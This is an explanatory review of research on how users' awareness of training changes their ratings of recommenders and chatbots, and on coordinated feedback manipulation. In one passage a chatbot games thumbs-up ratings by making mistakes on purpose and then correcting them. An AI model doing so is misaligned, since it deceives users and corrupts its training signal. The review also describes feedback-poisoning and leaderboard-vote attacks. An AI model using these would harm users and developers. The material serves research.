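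The instructions hardly changed how long people listened. Cen and colleagues had expected people to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would have made listening times vary more. The results pointed that way but were too weak to rule out chance. People can easily give or withhold a rating on purpose, but listening to one song for longer leaves less time for others. If chatbots are similar, a notice about thumbs ratings may change people's behavior more than a notice about copying or retrying, which people do because they need the text or a better answer.

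### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

Participants sometimes do what they think the researchers want, a problem known as *experimenter demand*. This is a concern here because telling people that an algorithm uses likes sounds rather like asking for them.

Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, can't be the main explanation. Their best evidence is that participants who expected recommendations were more active, even among those who had received no explanation of what the algorithm tracked. Participants had little basis for guessing that the researchers wanted more activity, because each saw only one description of the study and neither description explained how the algorithm worked. Those who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that none of the instructions mentioned, such as the pause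 button.

People who had heard about listening time also rated less, which supports the same conclusion, since nobody had asked them to. A third, weaker argument rests on age differences. When participants expected recommendations, those under 35 skipped 5.6 more songs within the first five seconds, while older participants skipped only 1.3 more. The researchers doubt that the effects of a wish to please would differ so much with age, but younger and older people could have different ideas about what a helpful participant does.

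If people rate songs strategically, to get better recommendations, then learning that ratings matter should have the largest effect on those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this *interaction effect*. They suggest that people who wanted good recommendations relied on their experience with other services and rated more songs whichever instruction they were given. But some participants may also have rated more songs because they took the instruction as a request to do so.

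The study may have been too small to settle this. Judging from the published margins of error, the instruction about likes would have had to produce nearly three more ratings in one half of the sample than in the other for the difference to be significant. That is about the size of the instruction's average effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Much of the change was conscious. After the sessions, 53 percent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs. This answer was 23 percentage points more common among those told about likes, and 16 points more common among those told about listening time, than among those given no explanation. Some people given no explanation also reported a change, perhaps because they had become used to the player.

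### How people train their own feeds

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use elsewhere, or hide things from them. About 47 percent described clearly strategic behavior, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because the question included examples of strategic behavior, which may have prompted people to agree, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, with results that varied widely.

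One participant said they hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the experiment but pressed thumbs-up anyway, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Others didn't give a thumbs-up to songs they enjoyed, because they didn't want to hear too many similar ones. People also described browsing in private mode, keeping separate YouTube accounts, and worrying about how a friend's search on their phone would affect their recommendations. To stop YouTube from pigeonholing them, one person pressed "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, and left videos playing in an empty room.

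The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song misrepresents what the listener thought of the song, but it accurately reflects their taste. A recommender will serve this person well if it uses the rating to suggest more punk, but not if it plays this song more often. The rating would also mislead a company that used ratings to decide which songs are good, because it would count the same as a thumbs-up from somebody who enjoyed the song.

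Strategic ratings can also distort an A/B test. Cen and colleagues describe a service that tries a new algorithm and sees users clicking on more of its recommendations. The service would normally take this as good news, but users might be giving more likes to correct recommendations that have become worse.

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) found similar habits on TikTok. Nearly 60 percent of the 100 American users they surveyed take deliberate steps to shape their feeds. Some make sure to watch the kinds of video they want more of, and some use likes and follows. One respondent likes animal and comedy videos when the feed becomes too dark, without necessarily enjoying them. Another watches videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they are uninteresting.

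Respondents to the survey also said what they would do if TikTok offered a private mode that didn't record their activity. About 30 percent said they would watch a wider range of videos. Some were concerned about privacy and didn't want anyone to connect them with embarrassing content. Others wanted to try something new, or to watch things they liked without clogging their feeds. For these people, knowing that TikTok learns from them already limits what they watch. Another 14 respondents said they would change nothing because a private mode would make their feeds less personal.

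People can steer a system only as well as they understand it. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents which of several videos they would watch if they wanted TikTok to show them more sports. Most picked videos about beard-cutting or weight loss over a song in a historic venue or a dog-training video. To see less make-up content, most picked football or weightlifting. More than half of the explanations relied on ideas about what men and women watch. These guesses may not match how TikTok groups its videos, in which case someone could watch many beard-cutting videos without being shown more sports.

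Haupt and colleagues also suggest that strategic behavior isn't a concern when a recommender uses explicit feedback, because people can press a button without having to watch a video they dislike. The music experiment is evidence against this. The instructions changed ratings more clearly than any other behavior, and some participants said they gave ratings they didn't mean. Buttons are also easy to use strategically because pressing one takes almost no effort.

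Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Most of the TikTok respondents were between 30 and 59, older than TikTok's typical audience. The surveys show that strategic feedback exists outside the laboratory, but they don't reliably measure how common it is.

### Turning down money to train an AI

People who train a feed are mostly trying to improve it for themselves. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis asked whether people would also give up a little money to improve an AI system. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

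People often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total, which they consider unfair, although a player who cared only about money in a single round would accept any offer above zero. Economists have studied the game for decades, so it is a well-understood way to test whether an announcement about AI training changes people's choices.

In the first experiment in Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), 217 people each played 24 rounds in which they received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI system and half from other people. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI system they would meet in a later session. These participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The others were not told about any training.

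The people who believed they were training an AI system rejected more offers of $3 or less, whether the offer came from a person or from the AI system. They may have done this for their own gain, since an AI system that had learned to make fairer offers would pay them more in the later session. The second experiment, with 339 people, therefore added a group who were told that only other participants would face the trained system. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face it themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who knew nothing about the training.

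Participants had little money at stake. They received 5 percent of their winnings from a single round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if the researchers happened to pick that round. People might be less principled if they had more to lose. The webcam icon may also have made participants feel watched and encouraged them to act as they thought they should. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that participants may have treated strangers' AI systems well in the hope that strangers would do the same for them.

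*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same basic result. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people back to play and told them that this time their choices would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI system before kept up their changed behavior.

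Treiman and colleagues think the new behavior had become a habit. People may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, if a company announced that it was training on user feedback and later stopped, its users might not return to their original behavior.

The team didn't ask participants about their motives, so it isn't clear whether people were deliberately trying to teach the AI system. Kool, one of the researchers, told the university that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all. Being told that their behavior would train the system may just have brought out their ordinary dislike of unfair offers.

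A follow-up study, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), tried to separate calculation from intuition by changing the AI system's role. Participants now trained it to respond to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. They still rejected unfair offers, even though a self-interested player should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money immediately and to teach the system to accept low offers from them later.

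The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. That is plausible, but someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI system ought to refuse unfair offers, even at their own expense. Either way, people weren't trying to get the most for themselves. Someone who learns that thumbs ratings train a chatbot might similarly mark down a joke they enjoyed because they feel chatbots should be serious. That rating would reflect their view of how chatbots ought to behave, and would be weaker evidence of whether the answer helped.

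### When the effects fall on strangers

Ratings that train a chatbot affect many people besides the rater, so it matters whether raters care about those effects. The ultimatum-game experiments suggest that people do. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a less encouraging result.

The researchers used a *dictator game*, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. In the summer of 2020, 161 students in Frankfurt each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with an anonymous partner. In many of these choices, students had to give up points for their partner to get more. An algorithm then used the choices to predict what each student would do in a 31st round, and the researchers paid both players according to its prediction. All the students knew this from the beginning.

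One group learned that their choices would also help train the algorithm that decided for a pair of strangers in the future. This made no difference to how they divided the points. Tying the students' later payment to the future pair's results also made no difference, as long as a student was sure to receive half of what the future decider got.

In one group, the students had a 50 percent chance that their later payment would depend on the future receiver's share instead of the future decider's. These students made fairer choices and more often gave up points of their own to increase the total. Self-interest can't fully explain this, because about 90 percent of their expected earnings still came from the decider's share.

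These results don't necessarily contradict the ultimatum-game studies. Everyone in Frankfurt knew that they were training an algorithm, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of hearing about strangers. The students also had euros at stake instead of cents. Each group had only 30 to 34 deciders, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. But the experiment suggests that mentioning other people in a notice won't necessarily make users rate more carefully. Chatbot users resemble the students who might switch places in one respect, because other people's ratings have shaped the answers they receive. A notice would probably have to point this out.

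The number of other raters may matter too. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, varied how much each person's choices counted in training an algorithm. When responsibility was spread more widely, people made more selfish choices, and the algorithms trained on those choices also favored selfish decisions. They think that large datasets give people an excuse, since any one person's contribution hardly matters.

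This is a problem for a company that wants both honest notices and careful ratings. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so an accurate notice would have to state that a single rating usually has very little influence on the model. Users who took this seriously might put less thought into their ratings. However, judging an answer is a different task from dividing money, and a careless rating only saves the rater a little time.

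### People who skip the notice

Most of these experiments made the information hard to miss, but real notices are easy to ignore. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) again used the ultimatum game. They let some participants decide whether their choices would train an AI system for future participants, and these participants could also read how the training would use their data.

Most people agreed to the training, but most did not read the information about it. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, the researchers compared brief and detailed versions of the information. People spent about the same time reading each, and their behavior changed to a similar degree.

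Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes their behavior only if they engage with the information. The comparison between people who read the information and those who didn't is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, because people chose whether to read it. Those who did may have been more conscientious or more interested in AI, and might have rejected more unfair offers even without reading it.

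The finding still matters for companies that disclose training only in a privacy policy. If few users read the policy, the disclosure may change only those users' feedback. The company then has ratings from both informed and uninformed users and usually can't tell which are which. Asking for consent could add another bias, because people who agree to training may differ from those who refuse. To account for this, a company would need to record what each user had seen before giving a rating, which would mean collecting more data about them.

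### From the laboratory to the thumbs button

None of these studies tested whether a notice changes the thumbs ratings people give a chatbot in public use. Frik and colleagues say there is little user research on feedback tools for generative AI. They hypothesize that well-designed tools could give people a greater sense of control and increase their trust. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed people about what goes wrong in conversations with chatbots and how people try to repair it. Neither study told some users more about training than others and compared their ratings.

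The laboratory results may not carry over to real products, partly because people rate so much less often there. Participants in the music experiment had little to do except listen and click. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes nine weeks in which 372 people used a coding assistant called Cider Chat. They gave only around 200 thumbs ratings in about 36,000 turns of conversation, or about one for every 180 turns. Someone trying to fix a program has little reason to rate each answer, and may not stop to read a notice either.

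Rare ratings also make a test harder to run. Suppose researchers showed a notice to half of Cider Chat's users for nine weeks. Each half would normally give about 100 ratings, so the notice would have to raise the number by roughly 30 percent before chance became an unlikely explanation. The increase would actually have to be larger, because a few enthusiastic users can supply many of the ratings. A company with millions of users would not have this problem. OpenAI already runs A/B tests and could show different notices to different groups.

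The experiments so far show that information changes people's behavior, but not whether it makes their feedback more accurate. Cen and colleagues recorded how many songs people rated but did not check whether the ratings were sincere, and they leave open whether strategic behavior gets people better recommendations. Choices in the ultimatum game can't be checked for accuracy, because there is no correct response to an offer of $2 out of $10. Treiman and colleagues treat people's usual choices as the baseline, but a developer might reasonably prefer the choices people make when they know that an AI system will learn from them.

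For some chatbot answers, researchers could test whether users rate more accurately when they know that their ratings train the model. They could plant errors in a set of answers, tell only some users about the training, and compare how often each group presses thumbs-down on the wrong answers and thumbs-up on the right ones.

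## When informed feedback is more accurate and when it misleads

People who know that a system learns from their reactions can use them to teach it what they want. They can also exaggerate, hide their tastes or try to outweigh other users. Mathematical models and experiments on teaching help predict when knowing about the learning will make people's ratings more accurate.

### Skipping an enjoyable video

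Cen and colleagues describe naive and strategic feedback with a model. A platform shows a user an item *Z*, such as a video, and the user responds with a behavior *B*, such as watching or skipping it. The user's enjoyment of the combination is *U*(*Z*, *B*). A *policy* is a rule for how to respond to each item.

Under the *naive policy*, the user chooses whatever is most enjoyable at that moment:

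*B* = the behavior that maximizes *U*(*Z*, *B*)

Under the *strategic policy*, the user chooses the rule with the highest expected total enjoyment over all *T* rounds, given what they believe about the platform's algorithm:

π = the policy that maximizes E[*U*(*Z*₁, *B*₁) + *U*(*Z*₂, *B*₂) + … ], summed over rounds 1 to *T*

Here E stands for the expected value. If there is only one round, the two policies are the same.

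Some invented numbers show why someone might skip an enjoyable cat video to keep their feed from filling up with cats. Suppose the cat video is worth 1 point of enjoyment. Each video in a feed full of cats is worth 0.4 points on average, and each video in a varied feed is worth 0.6:

| | This video | Next ten videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Skip | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A naive user watches the video, while a strategic user skips it. If the strategic user expected to see fewer than five more videos, watching would be the better choice for them too.

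The choice also depends on how the user thinks the algorithm works. Someone who believes it tracks only likes can watch the video without clicking like. If one view would not have filled the feed with cats, the user who skipped the video gave up something enjoyable for nothing.

### How much a thumbs-up reveals

A thumbs-up is evidence of satisfaction only if satisfied users press the button more often than dissatisfied ones. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence:

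odds of satisfaction after a click = odds before the click × (click rate of satisfied users ÷ click rate of dissatisfied users)

Consider another invented example, in which 500 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an answer. Without a notice, 10 percent of the satisfied users and 2 percent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-up. The odds start even and rise to 5 to 1 after a click, which is an 83 percent chance of satisfaction. The company then adds a notice explaining that ratings train the chatbot, and the click rates could change in either of these ways:

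| | No notice | Notice mainly prompts satisfied users | Notice prompts both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who click | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Total clicks | 60 | 165 | 225 |
| Chance that a user who clicked is satisfied | 83% | 91% | 67% |

Dissatisfied users might press thumbs-up on a useless answer because they liked its friendly tone and want the chatbot to keep it. The last column has the most clicks, but each is weaker evidence. Even counting what the company can infer from users who don't click, it learns only about as much from these 225 clicks as from the original 60.

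It learns that much only if it knows the rates have changed. If it still assumes that 83 percent of clicks come from satisfied users, it will count about 188 satisfied users among the 225, when there are 150.

### When people teach a machine

People have a good reason to teach a machine if it will use what it learns to help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to work it out from the human's behavior.

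In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a sign of a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9.

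If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth only 1.00, but the robot learns that the preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The naive choice correctly shows which item the human prefers but misleads the robot about how strong that preference is.

The researchers also simulated a robot that had to learn which parts of a map a person valued. Across 500 random sets of preferences, it learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from ones that simply earned the most reward. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger versions of the game. In their solutions, the simulated human taught the robot, and the robot served the human better by interpreting the behavior as teaching.

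Real people can teach this way too. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a good teacher picks examples that rule out other interpretations. For instance, a good teacher would illustrate even numbers with "2, 18, 202" rather than "2, 2, 2", because someone who saw only "2, 2, 2" might think the lesson was about the number 2.

In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid toward one of three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the goal, while others were paid according to how well a partner did after seeing their route. For two of the goals, people who were showing a partner approached from the direction that made their destination clearest in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

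In the other experiment, people crossed a grid where stepping on certain colors of tile lost them points. Those who knew another person would learn from their route took detours across several safe colors, and some went back and forth between them. A standard learning algorithm inferred the tiles' values more accurately from these routes, even though it assumed people were just trying to score points.

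This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Participants knew which tiles were safe and earned more if the learner did well. They could also express more with a route than users can with a thumbs button, which offers only two messages. *Show or Tell?* (2020) is less encouraging about people's teaching skills. It reports that most people who had to teach a game by demonstration played for the highest score. When they did something else, it found no clear teaching strategy, such as picking up a single object to show its value. People may therefore know that a system is learning from them without knowing how to teach it.

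People also use rewards to communicate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. Their feedback fit better with expecting the animal to treat each reward as a comment on what it had just done than with expecting it to collect as much reward as it could. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, makes the same case and adds that people teach differently depending on what they expect of the learner.

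This could cause problems for chatbots, because training treats a thumbs-up as something to maximize. Suppose users press thumbs-up whenever a chatbot corrects a mistake. They mean "that's better", but a model could earn more approval by making mistakes on purpose and then correcting them. Telling users only that their ratings train the model would not warn them about this.

### When a system misjudges its users

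A system can also be wrong about whether people are teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who just does a task, with a pedagogic person, who tries to inform the robot while doing it.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is forbidden. That conclusion may be wrong, because the person may be literal and have happened to choose the pavement.

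Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible combinations have the same order in any game where the human and the robot share a goal, although neighboring combinations can tie:

| Rank | Person | Robot assumes the person is | Why it does at least as well as the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic | Pedagogic | This robot is the best match for a pedagogic person |
| 2 | Pedagogic | Literal | Teaching improves on literal behavior with this robot |
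| 3 | Literal | Literal | This robot is the best match for a literal person |
| 4 | Literal | Pedagogic | |

Wrongly assuming that people are teaching is therefore the more dangerous mistake. Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the colored-tile data that Ho and colleagues collected. The robot that took people literally did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference could have been due to chance.

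One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people in the teaching group. But this did not fully explain the result, because the robot that expected teaching still did better in simulations with the same mix of people. Real people also differed from the model in ways the researchers could not identify. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behavior more accurately did not help either.

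A company that adds a notice should therefore be careful about how it interprets silence. If it assumes everyone has read the notice and is now teaching the chatbot, it will treat an unpressed thumbs-up button as deliberate disapproval, even though many of those users will never have read the notice. But interpreting feedback as before isn't always safe either, because Milli and Dragan's proof covers only people who share the robot's goal. It doesn't apply to a user who presses thumbs-up for an unhelpful answer to get more of its friendly tone.

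### Exaggerating to avoid a bad feed

People may distort their behavior even when the system is designed to give them what they want. Haupt and colleagues show this with a *signaling game*, in which one player's actions reveal private information to another. In their game, a platform's only aim is for users to enjoy what they watch. It commits to a rule for turning viewing habits into recommendations. Users know the rule when they choose what to watch during a trial period, and the platform then applies it to their choices.

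In one of their examples, a majority and a minority of users both like 90 percent of mainstream videos. The majority also likes all the videos made for it, while the minority likes 90 percent of the videos made for it. Neither group likes the other's videos, and later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial period. Minority users then avoid mainstream videos completely, because watching any could lead the platform to mistake them for majority users.

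According to Haupt and colleagues, minority users also watch every minority video, including those they dislike. This part of the example is less convincing because the platform's rule already recommends minority videos to anyone who has avoided everything else, so these users gain nothing by watching the ones they dislike. Some TikTok users in the researchers' survey reported finishing videos that didn't interest them, but the example does not fully explain why.

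When members of a group exaggerate their tastes, they can make recommendations worse for one another. The platform concludes that the group's tastes are more extreme than they are, so it is less likely to recognize a member who watches what they actually enjoy. In an extreme version of the example, almost everyone likes almost all mainstream videos, and the platform could do nearly as well by showing everyone mainstream videos without learning anything about individual users.

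One remedy is for the platform to credibly promise to ignore views of mainstream videos, so that minority users could watch them without worrying about their feeds. The platform would lose some evidence about its users' tastes, so its later recommendations could get worse. Haupt and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to minority tastes and choosing more informative videos for the trial period.

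The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform makes recommendations. Real users have to guess, and those who guess wrong could distort their behavior just as much and get nothing in return.

### Raters who want different things

A feed can show each user something different, but when ratings train a shared chatbot, users' preferences can conflict. Someone who wants blunt medical answers and someone who wants gentle ones may both use their ratings to try to shift the model toward what they prefer.

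A method of combining feedback is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody really cares about, which gives that rater extra influence.

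Averages are easy to manipulate. Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7. The average and the median (the middle answer) are both 5. If the person who wants 7 says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, which is closer to what they want, but the median stays at 5.

Training a chatbot involves many features at once, and a perfect defense against strategic raters sacrifices much of the possible benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a voting theorem to show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, such a method with 100 raters would achieve no more than 1 percent of the best possible average benefit.

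*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses *random dictatorship* as its main example of a strategyproof method. The developer draws one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a report matters only if its author is drawn, and in that case a truthful report gives that rater the best result. The method is wasteful because the developer ignores everyone else's preferences in that draw.

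Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. A developer estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible case. People can still gain a little by misreporting, but the most they can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. This limit depends on assumptions about the system, including that the developer can adjust its features independently.

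This method would suit paid annotators better than chatbot users, who each give few ratings. Anthropic and Google also detach feedback from users' accounts, which would make it hard to estimate what any one user wants. This privacy measure could therefore make it harder to protect the model from strategic ratings.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting and decision methods, argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. If that is true of ordinary users, a more detailed notice could make their feedback worse. But the proofs show only what a determined rater could do. Most people who press thumbs-up have little to gain from lying, because one rating hardly affects a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, though organized groups have more influence.

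### Poor feedback without any strategy

People can also give misleading feedback without meaning to. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot. They may also understand the same question differently. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

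The new verdicts were not necessarily right, but the change shows how much can depend on people who may have no settled view. Telling them that their answers train a model won't give them a settled view, though it might encourage some to skip the question.

A developer can try to estimate which users are reliable. The method in *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This may help filter out random clicking, but it could also discount people with sincere but unusual tastes.

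A better interface can address other problems. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues describe four barriers to good feedback. Chatbots lose track of the user's goal, and their claims are hard to check. Users often give too little detail, and they struggle to explain what is wrong. One participant said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Some inexperienced users didn't know they could give a chatbot feedback.

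The researchers built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface that lets users highlight part of an answer and comment on it, compare answers side by side, and get advice on a message before sending it. It can also ask questions to help turn a vague complaint into a specific request. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT:

| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
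| Feedback that referred to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of feedback | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The improvement in clarity was small enough to be due to chance. People still wrote vague requests such as "Need one more version", even though they felt FeedbackGPT made it easier to express themselves. Nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Participants did not rate the finished writing or their own productivity significantly higher.

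The study measured written comments that help a chatbot during a conversation, and did not train a model on them. More specific comments would probably make better training data, but only if people made the extra effort outside an experiment. Sharma and colleagues also recommend showing users how companies use their feedback after the conversation, because people give more feedback when they can see its benefits. FeedbackGPT did not do this, so the experiment did not test the recommendation.

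### What a notice needs in order to help

A notice is most likely to improve feedback when users want the same thing from the system. Programmers on one team, for example, mostly want code that works, so they have little reason to mislead a coding tool that learns only from them. Users of a public chatbot may want opposite answers to the same political question, which gives them more reason to exaggerate.

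The effect of informing users also depends on the company's aims. Suppose a video app is designed to keep people watching, and a user wants to spend less time on it. Accurate data on which videos the user can't resist would help the app keep them there longer. A notice explaining this might lead the user to hide those preferences, which would make the data less accurate but could leave the user better off.

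Users also need to understand how the company uses their ratings. If they think a thumbs-up only adjusts their own chatbot's tone, they may press it for a friendly answer that is wrong. If the company treats that click as a sign of accuracy, it will train everyone's chatbot on a rating it has misread. Telling users what the rating should measure, as well as what it will change, would help.

Finally, to interpret informed feedback correctly, the company has to find out how the notice changed people's behavior. It could show the notice to a random half of its users, then survey a random sample of each half about their satisfaction. It could then compare the survey answers with the clicks to estimate whether the notice had made a thumbs-up stronger evidence of satisfaction, as in the 91 percent case, or weaker, as in the 67 percent case. For factual questions, it would also have to check the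 chatbot's answers, because users can be satisfied with wrong ones.

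## Deliberate manipulation of feedback and the case for secrecy

A company could accept that notices help honest users and still refuse to publish them because they might also help people who want to corrupt the feedback. *Feedback manipulation* is false or coordinated feedback meant to change a system for other people. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that even one user's ratings can alter a model's behavior for everyone.

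Many people who give feedback strategically only want better results for themselves, like the TikTok users Haupt and colleagues surveyed. A company has little reason to keep secrets from them, because it also wants them to like what they see. Other people act together to change what strangers see, sometimes to correct what they consider an injustice. Attackers want to promote a product, spread a falsehood or damage a service, even if this harms other users. Secrecy is worthwhile only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders everyone else.

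### Groups that change what others see

On TikTok, readers have organized to interact more with books by marginalized authors because they believed the app was suppressing them. Such efforts may be fairly common. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

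Fedorova and colleagues also modeled when a campaign like this works. Their recommender starts from a table of how much each user likes each item. It can't learn every entry, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table. A large group with similar tastes forms a strong pattern, but a small group with different tastes may form one too weak to keep. In that case, the recommender shows the small group popular items that its members don't like.

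A small invented example shows the calculation. Eight readers rate a popular book 5, two other readers rate a niche book 5, and all the remaining ratings are 0. Mathematicians measure the strength of each pattern with a number called a singular value. Here it is 14.1 for the popular book (5 × √8) and 7.1 for the niche book (5 × √2). If the recommender ignores everything below 7.5, it recommends the popular book to all ten readers. Now suppose some of the eight give the niche book a 3, although it doesn't interest them:

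| Readers who help | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the two niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | The popular book |
| Four of the eight | 7.8 | The niche book |
| All eight | 5.9 | The popular book |

All ten readers get the book they prefer when there are four helpers, but the campaign fails with eight because everyone who rates the popular book now also rates the niche one, and the table contains mostly one shared pattern.

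Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a campaign improves recommendations for the niche item's fans without making them worse for anyone else. Roughly, the helpers' ratings must be high enough to lift the niche pattern above the cutoff, but lower than their ratings for their own favorites, because otherwise the recommender could misclassify the helpers as fans. People with other unusual tastes gain nothing unless someone campaigns for their favorites too.

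The platform can gain as well. If it wants accurate recommendations, it benefits because more people now get what they like. If it makes money from engagement, the helpers' extra clicks are valuable to it, even though the helpers may think of them as a protest.

To test the idea on more realistic data, the researchers trained language models to recommend young-adult books, using records from 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. They altered the data to simulate a campaign for ten little-known authors, joined by 80 percent of the readers of very popular books. Before the campaign, the model recommended one author's book to 1 of 15 readers who would have wanted it. Afterward it recommended the book to all 15, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of mainstream readers, and each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test.

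Much smaller groups can have an effect when they choose their actions well. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested this on a recommender released by the streaming service Deezer. They simulated fans who add a new song at carefully chosen points in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

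Groups can also do harm. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) studied a recommender that uses clicks on a "Not Interested" button to limit unwanted videos. It sets one filter for all users, strict enough to keep the average share of unwanted videos below a target. If a group falsely reports harmless videos, the measured share rises and the filter becomes stricter for everyone. The recommender then replaces the filtered videos with ones people have already seen.

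In simulations with data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, a group of 1 percent of users could lower a standard measure of recommendation quality by up to 20 percent for everyone else. The group had this much influence because honest users almost never report videos. It could not suppress a chosen topic, though, because the filter depends on how many videos people report, not on their topics.

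Secrecy would hinder both the helpful campaigns and the harmful ones, so it is a poor way to separate them. It may not hinder either much, since the TikTok readers acted on their own theories about the app.

### How many votes move a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking of models. Developers value a high rank, so they have a motive to cheat. The site protects itself partly by keeping secret which models wrote the answers until visitors have voted.

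*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that the secret was easy to break. Simple software could tell whether a particular model had written an answer with more than 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears:

| Change in the target model's rank | False votes | Conversations needed |
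|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs far more conversations than votes because the site picks models at random and most conversations don't include the target. Models near the bottom of the ranking have fewer votes and are easier to move. One rose four places with 381 false votes.

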